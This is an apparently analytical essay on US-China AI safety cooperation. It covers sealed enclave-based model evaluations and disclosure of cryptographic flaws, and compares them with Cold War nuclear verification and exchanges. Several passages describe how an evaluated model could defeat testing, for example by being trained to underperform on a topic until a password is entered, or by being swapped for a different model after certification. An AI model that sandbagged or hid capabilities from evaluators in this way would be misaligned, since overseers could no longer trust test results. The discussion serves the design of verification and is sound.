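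Discussing public work also helps each side learn how seriously the other takes it. An American can't tell from a Chinese paper on loss of control whether the people who advise Beijing take it seriously. After two days of discussion, the American has a better idea, and the Chinese participants know this. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, includes a speaker's account of unofficial talks on loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and the meaning of basic terms. The speaker found that many experts on both sides had similar concerns, whatever their politics.

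So the two objections apply to different kinds of knowledge. Sharing what is already public carries little risk and mainly improves mutual understanding. Sharing what is still secret could be much more useful, but the people who share it have to decide case by case whether the benefit justifies the risk of what the rival would learn.

### Flaws that everyone shares

Some discoveries are harder to classify as safe to share, because disclosing them helps everyone both defend against attacks and carry them out. AI labs faced this problem with weaknesses in encryption in December 2026.

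On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so no software update could remove them. The companies had told the American government, which on 2 December called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses.

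The companies published the remedy but kept the attack secret. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries. They also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Their own systems are due to switch in the first half of 2027, which gives some idea of how long the repair takes for a company in a hurry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, confirms that these weaknesses prompted the National Security Agency's warning.

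Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November, the company published a quantum attack on some lattice-based cryptography, a leading kind of post-quantum encryption. That attack would need enormous resources to threaten real systems. Anthropic seems to publish attacks that break nothing people depend on and withhold those that would affect many people.

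The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued for openness in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that people who find a flaw in a working system should disclose it carefully and allow time for repairs, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography because generations of outsiders have tried to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept within one country or a handful of labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

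The labs cited Goldwasser in support, and they agree with her on the main point, differing mostly in emphasis. If others will soon make the same discovery, secrecy can work only for a time, and the labs' own experience suggests that time may be short. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could too, perhaps in China. But the labs' statement sets no date for publishing the methods, and until the labs publish them, independent cryptographers can't check how serious the flaws are or whether the recommended replacement is enough.

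Partial disclosure has other drawbacks. A capable rival learns that there is something to find and that AI can find it, while the public is left uncertain. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the labs and the government coordinated their statements.

Still, the labs' choice was probably right for the first few months. Banks in Shanghai and New York can adopt post-quantum encryption equally easily without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method at once would have helped attackers immediately, while most defenders would have needed months or years to switch.

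The labs withheld information to protect the public, but Chinese officials have reason to see it as a possible weapon. The American government learned of the flaws first, and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Until Chinese systems have switched, Beijing can't know whether American agencies are using the flaws against them. An early private warning to China might have eased that fear, but it would also have given Chinese codebreakers a head start against everyone who hadn't yet switched.

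The United States and China may find it easier to work together on flaws in ordinary software. The former American officials in Kimmel's poll gave only two of the twelve topics a better than even chance of productive talks, and one was using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Both countries run the same public code, so a repair made in either one protects both. But publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then exploit it in systems that haven't been updated.

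Flaws in AI models could be the hardest safety knowledge to share without giving away secrets. If an American lab found a way to strip the safeguards from almost any model, there would be no replacement safeguards known to work. Cryptographers, by contrast, had a replacement ready before the weaknesses in the old method came to light. Developers who have published their weights also can't recall the copies. A Chinese developer told only that its models had a flaw couldn't repair it, so the Americans would have to hand over the attack or leave the flaw open.

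## Testing and verifying a rival's models without exposing them

Outsiders can't learn whether a safeguard works on a rival's model unless somebody tests it, and a lab that fears theft won't hand its weights to testers. The testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a lab that sees them can train its model to pass. Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads.

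### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed warheads, and inspectors could check compliance by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would be harder to check, because inspectors would need to confirm that the object in a container was a real warhead. A radiation detector could help with that, but its readings would reveal the warhead's design.

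An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyses the readings and shows only a green light or a red one. Neither side can easily trust it. The host must be sure that it doesn't leak secret readings, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green, even though the host will probably keep it between visits. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that information barriers complicate the equipment, which makes both checks harder.

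The choice of test also matters. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But a host that knows the minimum can remove any plutonium above it and still pass.

Glaser and colleagues proposed a method that never records the secret. It relies on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags holding the same number of marbles, and wants to convince Bob of this without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob chooses nine pairs to inspect. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals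 match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell what that number was.

To cheat, Alice would have to prepare one unequal pair of bags and hope that Bob left it until last. Her chance of success would be one in ten, or one in a thousand if they ran the procedure three times.

In the warhead version, neutron counts replace the marbles. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the same starting pattern. The inspector chooses which set to use on a warhead already accepted as genuine and which to use on the one under test. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. In the 2012 simulations of a simplified object, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the three researchers' later article in *Nature*, suggests that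 similar techniques could compare other confidential data without measuring it.

The method proves only that two objects match. If the host supplied a fake reference warhead, matching fakes would pass even a perfect comparison. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness.

### A sealed test, step by step

Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so American testers can usually download and test them on their own computers. Sealed tests would matter most for closed American models and for any models that Chinese labs don't release.

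Suppose a Chinese institute has written 500 secret questions to find out whether a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and an American lab agrees to the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the parts of a suitable procedure:

1. The lab publishes a fingerprint of the weights. A standard formula, called a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file.

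2. Both sides approve a sealed computer, known as a secure enclave. Its manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses them to sign a statement of exactly what software it is running, and it encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the building can't read it. Each side compares the signed statement with software it has already examined.

3. The lab sends in its encrypted weights and the institute sends in its encrypted questions. The lab's program for running the model may contain trade secrets, so the lab can black out parts of it. Software in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, such as adding tables of numbers, none of which can send data out.

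4. Once both sides have approved the run, the enclave puts the questions to the model, and a marking program counts the dangerous answers. Only the count comes out. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is lost.

5. The enclave issues a certificate, which goes into a public log.

The certificate has roughly this form:

C = Sign(H(S), H(W), H(T), R)

S is the software in the enclave, W the model's weights, T the test, R the result and H the hash function. Only the chip can produce the signature. Anyone can check that H(W) matches the fingerprint the lab published, so the lab can't submit a less dangerous model for testing under the same name.

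Very little information leaks this way. A count between 0 and 500 carries less than nine bits, while a terabyte of weights contains eight trillion. The Chinese institute would still learn how well the model does on biology questions, which the lab might prefer to hide. A pass-or-fail result would reveal less, but it would also be less useful for judging how close the model was to the limit.

### The first test of a closed commercial model

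In August 2026 Google tried this with a real product, a closed Gemini model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers had examined the model without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see the testers' questions. A 2024 trial with the British AI institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset.

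This time the test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single NVIDIA chip. AVERI, an American research institute, tested the model with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that this kind of enclave slows computing by less than 5 per cent.

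AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the model's answers themselves, so the answers left the enclave, not just a score. That did no harm between friendly organisations, but a rival could study the answers. Although a few hundred are far too few for serious distillation, good answers about weapons could be dangerous on their own.

The trial also fell short of the full procedure in ways that would matter much more between rivals. Google couldn't rewrite its program using only openly published components, so the testers couldn't inspect all the code, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders couldn't rebuild parts of the operating system to check them. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the statement of what the sealed computer was running.

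### What a score would leave unproved

An enclave protects its users as long as the chipmaker and the cloud company don't conspire against them. AVERI can reasonably assume they won't, but Beijing would have to trust two American companies subject to US law. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a government could direct a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the lab all at once.

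Enclaves have also failed without any conspiracy. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had passed a demanding certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD processors. The maker usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip leaves the factory.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. An American lab could use one machine from NVIDIA and one from Huawei, which has also worked on enclave features. If the two results agreed, each government could rely on the machine it trusted. But the weights and test questions would be inside both machines, so a hidden weakness in either could expose them.

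A shared building might work better. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers, so it knows they work as claimed. The inspected side controls the room around them, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much data comes out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but the arrangement would take a lot of construction and diplomacy.

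Cryptographic proofs might one day remove the need to trust hardware. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. In its present form, the proof reveals so much of the weights that a company using it with a closed model would end up publishing the model.

Even if the enclave is sound, the lab could get a good score and then serve its customers a different model. Schnabl and colleagues propose sending customers' questions to a second enclave, which would check the model's fingerprint before loading it and attach proof of the score to each answer. Their prototype, which ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors, cost $5.80 for every 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a graphics chip without an enclave. They expect suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about fivefold. The second enclave would let customers check a public service,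 but outsiders could not check a model that the lab used only for its own research or supplied to an army.

Keeping test questions secret stops a lab from training its model on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a main reason for secrecy, since a developer could otherwise train a model to underperform, or to behave safely, on those questions alone. But the lab in the example would still know that the Chinese test was about pathogens. It could train the model to underperform on the whole subject until someone entered a password, and the certificate would still accurately report the test results.

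Testers usually guard against this by trying new prompts after seeing the first answers, but that would let more information out of the enclave. Baker and colleagues consider physically isolating human testers, or using an AI agent instead and wiping its memory afterwards. In 2025 they weren't sure when agents would be capable enough. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so building one that both governments trust may now be the harder task.

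The biggest gap is that a government could choose not to submit a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking a country's declared uses of computing power as a separate task from checking that it has declared them all. To find undeclared uses, inspectors might trace chips from the factory, compare a data centre's power use with its declared work, or talk to employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and a secret project of that size would have many people who could reveal it. As AI does more of the research, such a project will probably need fewer people.

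### How ready the methods are

Methods that rely on people are much further along than those that rely on new hardware.

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Declared chips are where they should be | Inspectors could start now |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Someone has broken a rule | Need little preparation, but a small loyal team could defeat them |
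| Sealed test on one chip, between partners | A particular model got a particular score | Google and its partners did this in 2026 |
| Sealed test of a large model, between rivals | The same, when neither side trusts the other's hardware | Needs more research |
| Chips that record how much computing they do | A training run stayed under a limit | At least five years from wide use |

The last estimate comes from Ansari's (2026) review of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and getting enough of them into data centres would take another four years. If the work began now, an agreement could rely on them sometime between 2032 and 2034.

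Ansari also put sealed testing for governments in the "requires R&D" category, partly because the enclaves available on AI chips worked on only one chip at a time. Google's trial four months later is consistent with that assessment, because it used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips. Trask and colleagues name a cluster of connected enclaves as their next goal.

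Funding for research on devices that could check what AI chips are doing has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found one set of grants worth $4.1 million in 2024, and plans for another $2 million to $10 million the following year. They estimate that replacing four million high-end chips that had faulty security features would cost $120 billion. Paying good hackers to attack the designs before the chips are mass-produced would cost far less.

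Technology may not be the slowest part of verification. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and reviewing each other's code delayed them more than computing did, even though all the parties to that trial wanted it to succeed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal and commercial obstacles could stop verification before technical ones do. It leaves open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home.

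### Joint tests without China

Governments that trust each other already test models together. Several of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, which doesn't include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

In one exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. They used public tests on a mix of open and closed models. According to UK AISI, they cared less about the scores than about how to test agents properly, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the results. The institutes also concluded that traditional tests don't reliably show how agents behave.

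This finding complicates using a sealed test to settle disputes. If the Chinese institute's marking program differed slightly from the American lab's, the two could get quite different scores from the same model. Friendly institutes would look for the cause, but rivals might suspect cheating. Rivals would need to agree on the method first, and could practise on open models with public questions.

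China could have joined the exercise on agents without seeing any secret tests, so secrecy alone can't explain its absence. Singapore could help, since its institute has experience with both kinds of testing. Baker and colleagues think a country might trust a third party more than its rival to run a test in good faith, though a third party would take longer to set up and wouldn't have the support of a great power's intelligence agencies.

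### Claude Mythos

The other side can learn about a model from a sealed test, but sometimes it wants to use the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company wouldn't release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems.

MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the Commerce Department issued its export order, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. By mid-July the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, but it still limited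 the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

There is a good case for giving Chinese defenders some access. Banks and hospitals in China run much of the same software as those elsewhere, and criminals who broke into them could use the same methods abroad. Chinese labs may build a comparable model before long, in which case refusing access would keep the capability from China only briefly. As with the encryption flaws, Beijing may suspect American agencies of exploiting the vulnerabilities Mythos finds, and excluding every Chinese institution from a defensive project makes that suspicion harder to answer.

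The case for refusal is that an attacker could use the same list of flaws. Anthropic couldn't check what a Chinese user did with the list, and a Chinese institution would find it hard to say no if its government asked for a copy. Many of the flaws would also be in American systems, and an attacker would need only one that hadn't been repaired.

If the think tank only wanted to know how dangerous Mythos was, a sealed test could have helped. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain's institute had already tested the model and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses, and that many other countries wanted to learn from its work. A Chinese institute could in principle have put its own questions to Mythos and received a score. But a bank that wants to repair its systems needs the full list of flaws, and an enclave that releases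 that list no longer limits what gets out.

Suppose a Chinese bank put its own code into an enclave with Mythos and took away the results. Anthropic wouldn't see the code, so it couldn't tell whether the code belonged to the bank or to an American power company. Anthropic could insist on inspecting the code first, but then the bank would have to reveal the inside of its systems to an American company.

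Refusing direct access was therefore probably right, for reasons that would apply to any state that might misuse the model, whether or not anyone called China the main threat. But the political opposition is stronger than those reasons justify. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls access for Chinese defenders "politically radioactive", and they advise the two governments to keep such access off the agenda. That opposition could also discourage officials from proposing a sealed test, which would be much safer.

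Chinese defenders can still benefit without access to the model if Glasswing's members use it to repair open-source software that both countries run. Software that only Chinese companies use would not be repaired this way, and its owners would have to wait for a Chinese model that could do the same work.

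## Safety cooperation between states that spied on each other

Politics may keep Chinese defenders away from Mythos for now, but governments have worked on the safety of more dangerous technologies with rivals that were stealing from them. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed a design that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had taken from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in a theft more serious than any known in AI. Washington and Moscow still cooperated on nuclear safety, which shows that states can do so while treating each other as espionage threats.

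### Locks for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared the basic designs of these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both governments saw the benefit, since an unauthorised explosion might start a war neither wanted. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads, so the Americans needed no elaborate procedure to protect their secrets. Relations were otherwise dreadful, as the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and put its pilot on trial, and the Cuban missile crisis followed two years later.

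Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* explains why it mattered that the early locks were simple. One side can share a simple device as an idea, and the other side's engineers can develop it themselves. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. To share that knowledge, experts from both sides have to spend a lot of time together discussing real equipment, and it is hard to discuss a safety device deep inside a warhead without discussing the warhead itself.

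China later asked the United States for help with the same kind of lock, and the United States refused. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen and brought back the request. The Department of Energy said that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. But the treaty is mainly meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and China had had one since 1964, so the legal objection looks weak.

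The refusal fits Ding's argument, because American locks had become much more intricate by then, but it fits a political explanation equally well. It may not have kept the technology from China for long, since by 1994 Los Alamos thought that China might have received help with the locks from Russia.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required far more contact. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they couldn't agree on how to check the size of an explosion, and the treaty went unratified. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They proposed that each side measure one of the other's explosions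 at the test site and compare methods.

The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and instruments record how quickly it shortens, which is faster for a bigger explosion. Because the measurement is taken in the surrounding ground, it can give the size of the explosion without anyone opening the warhead. Information barriers were later meant to do much the same thing, providing a useful result without revealing the weapon's design.

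The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. On the day of the second, President Reagan called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and urged the Soviets to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. That probably helped with secrecy, since a host that explodes a bomb only as a demonstration can choose one that reveals little.

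Both sides still revealed information they had long kept secret. An American participant told the newspaper that the United States had never before seen Soviet data on yields or geology. The geology mattered because shocks travel differently through different kinds of rock, so a government that knows the rock can make better estimates of other tests from far away.

The two countries spied on each other heavily throughout this period. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a naval officer who had sold American codes to Moscow for about 17 years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was selling the names of American agents to the KGB while the cables were being installed underground.

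The treaty came into force in 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), it was the first time the two governments had agreed to share data about their testing programmes. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Participants tend to remember such events warmly, so the ratified treaty is better evidence that the experiment worked. But Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to improve relations with Washington, and the same proposal might have failed in 1983.

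### Photographs by agreement

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. In March 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, a group of Western and former communist states signed the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), which allowed almost the same kind of flights. It came into force in 2002.

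According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Open Skies Treaty opened each member's whole territory to observation flights but allowed images no sharper than 30 centimetres in resolution. A visiting state had to give at least 72 hours' notice, which gave the host time to move sensitive equipment indoors. The host could change the route only for safety. To protect its secrets, it could also inspect the aircraft beforehand to make sure that it carried only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft.

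This is weaker evidence than the 1988 experiment, because the largest members, the United States and Russia, gave up less. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that most analysts expected the flights to add little to what American satellites already showed. The main gain went to allies that had no satellites. Russia restricted some flights, and the United States responded by limiting the length of flights over Hawaii and closing two air bases to Russian missions. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Still, the flights had gone on for 18 years between countries that spied on each other throughout.

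### What American and Chinese weapons scientists did together

China is the clearest case on the other side. Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear scientists grew quickly after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, and the Chinese were remarkably open at first. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three were associated with American intelligence analysis, and Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists.

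On such visits, Americans learned details about the depth and geology of China's test tunnels that later allowed the United States to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

In July of that year the State Department approved a formal exchange between the weapons laboratories, but limited it to arms control and keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. That covered Hecker's main concern, the security of China's nuclear material, but left out basic science and warhead safety, which he had also wanted to include. Los Alamos suspected that Chinese warheads lacked "one-point safety", a design rule under which an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive can't set off a significant nuclear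 blast.

Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, describes the controls in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). Officials from six American departments and agencies oversaw the contacts, a committee of Chinese weapons scientists approved everything on the Chinese side, and no American money went to China.

The work was mostly about guarding and counting nuclear material. The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, in a vault-like room holding real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and instruments for measuring it without opening the containers. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm system and accounting software. A year earlier, 18 scientists had travelled 28 hours from the weapons complex at Mianyang to a workshop on how technical experts help to control nuclear exports.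 The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

China still withheld a lot of information. The institute that had run its nuclear tests declined a joint study of seismic signals from mines because it feared the data could help outsiders work out the power of past explosions. In October 1994, while Hecker and four colleagues were visiting Mianyang, the organisation hosting them set off a nuclear test at Lop Nur, which Hecker didn't know about at the time.

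### What the Cox Report alleged

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, one of America's most advanced warheads. In 1998 a House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles, and that autumn it widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use parts of it in its own. It also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without proper control.

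The first charge was partly right. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the head of the CIA in April 1999, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign yet that the thefts had changed the forces China deployed. Scholars at Stanford criticised the Cox committee more harshly, for getting facts wrong and drawing conclusions that its evidence didn't support.

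The charge against the exchange was much weaker. A rebuttal, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, argues that elaborate controls were in place from the start, and Prindle had described them in print before the committee reported. The dates also fit the charge poorly, since China had the W-88 information by 1995 and the exchange held its first workshops in 1996. Scientists from the two countries had been visiting each other since the 1970s, so the dates don't rule out a leak through an earlier contact, but nobody has publicly shown that one occurred.

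In March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that the laboratory had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist suspected of the theft. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they accused him of moving a huge amount of restricted data to a computer that others could easily access, and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

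Lee's security violations were serious, and Hecker, who has no sympathy for the Cox Report, calls them "egregious". The case proved that Lee had been reckless with secrets, but it did not establish who had given China the W-88 information.

### What ended and what survived

The exchange stopped in 1999. Congress and US government agencies strongly discouraged contact, but it was Beijing that formally cut ties with the Energy Department's laboratories. Its reasons may have been partly unrelated to the Cox Report. That May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and China suspended arms control talks with Washington in response.

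The attempts to resume cooperation are better evidence that the accusation itself did damage. By late 2003 relations between the two governments were good, and leading scientists on both sides wanted to resume. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would agree to "legal" but wouldn't put "beneficial" in writing, because the Cox Report had persuaded so many people in Washington that only China could have gained.

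The wording mattered to Qian for personal reasons. Chinese media had spread the report's claims, and much of the public concluded that the country's celebrated bomb-makers had copied the Americans. Hu Side, the former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that this had hurt the academy, Qian and himself. Some pioneers found that even their families seemed to believe it. So an accusation aimed at American politicians and laboratory managers also humiliated the people in China whose cooperation the Americans needed. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that resuming the exchange was still a sensitive subject.

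Civilian cooperation did much better. American nuclear regulators kept working with their Chinese counterparts throughout. In 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration in Beijing, this time with a civilian institute. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and they later set up a large training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Hecker moved to Stanford and spent years running unofficial workshops with some of the same Chinese weapons experts.

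The losses were mostly on the military side. Talks about warhead safety and work on verifying a complete nuclear test ban had barely begun. Hecker isn't sure how many of the security improvements reached China's weapons storage sites. The Americans lost one of their few ways to learn about the Chinese weapons programme, which went on to build modern laboratories anyway. China also continued to work with Russia's weapons institutes. In the Russian sources Hecker reviewed, that work was mostly about weapons science, with little mention of the safety and security topics that interested the Americans.

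Hecker helped create the exchange and is hardly a neutral judge of it, but his account also contains the best argument against his view. He thinks the Chinese visitors cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, tested computer codes and tied experiments to those codes. Knowledge of how to run a good laboratory stays useful long after information about a weapon is out of date. China then rebuilt its weapons programme along similar lines.

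By this account, visitors could learn something valuable without seeing any classified documents. They probably learned most of it from university study and earlier visits rather than from workshops on alarm systems. Still, the tacit knowledge that makes complex safety devices hard to share may also be what an ambitious rival most wants to learn.

### Why one exchange failed

| Case | Political backing | Scope | Relative ability | Outcome |
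|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks for Soviet weapons, early 1960s | American government | A basic design | United States ahead | Shared |
| Locks for Chinese weapons, 1982 | A private visitor carried the request | Technical help with a device | United States far ahead | Refused |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Both leaders and their foreign ministers | Two explosions | Near parity | Treaty in force in 1990 |
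| Open Skies, 1992 | A treaty among many states | Photographs of limited detail | Near parity in weapons | Flights from 2002; Americans left in 2020 |
| US–China weapons laboratories, 1994–99 | Senior officials, but a hostile Congress | Safeguards and arms control | United States far ahead | Ended amid accusations |
| US–China civilian nuclear security, from 2004 | Good relations between leaders | Guarding nuclear material | United States ahead | Lasted for years |

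Spying can't explain why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed, because it happened in every case. Narrow scope alone can't explain it either, because the exchange with China covered less than the American laboratories' work with Russia in the same decade and still failed.

Rough parity helps but isn't essential, as the Soviet locks and the Olympic work show. Its main advantage may be political. The Americans carried out 1,054 nuclear tests in total, the Soviets 715 and the Chinese about 45. An American official could easily believe that the United States had something to learn from Soviet scientists, but it was harder to believe that of Chinese scientists, which is partly why the phrase "mutually beneficial" was unacceptable in a signed document.

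Political backing made more difference. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted the 1988 experiment, and few Americans could accuse Reagan of being soft on Moscow. The exchange with China depended on officials such as Charles Curtis, the deputy energy secretary, who left in 1997. Many Republicans in Congress wanted to blame the Clinton administration's friendliness to Beijing for the loss of American technology.

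Timing also mattered. The two explosions of 1988 took place within a month, and both governments could point to progress on a pending treaty. The China exchange was meant to build trust slowly, and its largest project was less than a year old when the accusations came.

The most important difference may be in how people saw scientific contact. Walker and Ames sold secrets in private, and hardly anyone blamed their crimes on physicists measuring explosions in Nevada, whereas the Cox committee treated contact between scientists as one of the ways China got its information. Cooperation can apparently survive a great deal of spying as long as people don't think the cooperation is itself a means of spying. A handful of cases can't prove this, and historians are more likely to write about exchanges that happened than about ones nobody dared to propose. But the cases do show that rivals who regard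 each other as spies can cooperate on safety.

For AI, this suggests that warning about Chinese theft in general may do less harm than claiming that it happens through safety meetings. It also suggests recording who attended the meetings, what they discussed and what each side gained, because someone will eventually ask, though the laboratories had such controls in the 1990s and still lost the public debate.

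### Where the comparison breaks down

A country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and tests to build the weapon, and Hecker believes that a shortage of test data limits China's warheads even today. A stolen AI model, however, runs as soon as the thief has loaded it onto enough chips, and further copies cost almost nothing. One careless visit could therefore do more damage at a frontier lab than it would have done at Los Alamos.

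Governments also owned the nuclear secrets, so in 1988 two of them could decide what to reveal, order their scientists to reveal it, and take responsibility afterwards. American model weights belong to companies that compete with each other as well as with China. If Washington agreed to a joint test with Beijing, a lab might object, perhaps because it feared that details would reach its American rivals. A lab that wanted an exchange might find no official willing to defend it.

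The nuclear agreements also covered simpler subjects. An explosion's power is measured in kilotons, but no single number measures how dangerous an AI model is. A lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive, whereas many AI safeguards are built into a model's training and may also make the model more useful, so a lab can't hand them over as it could a lock.

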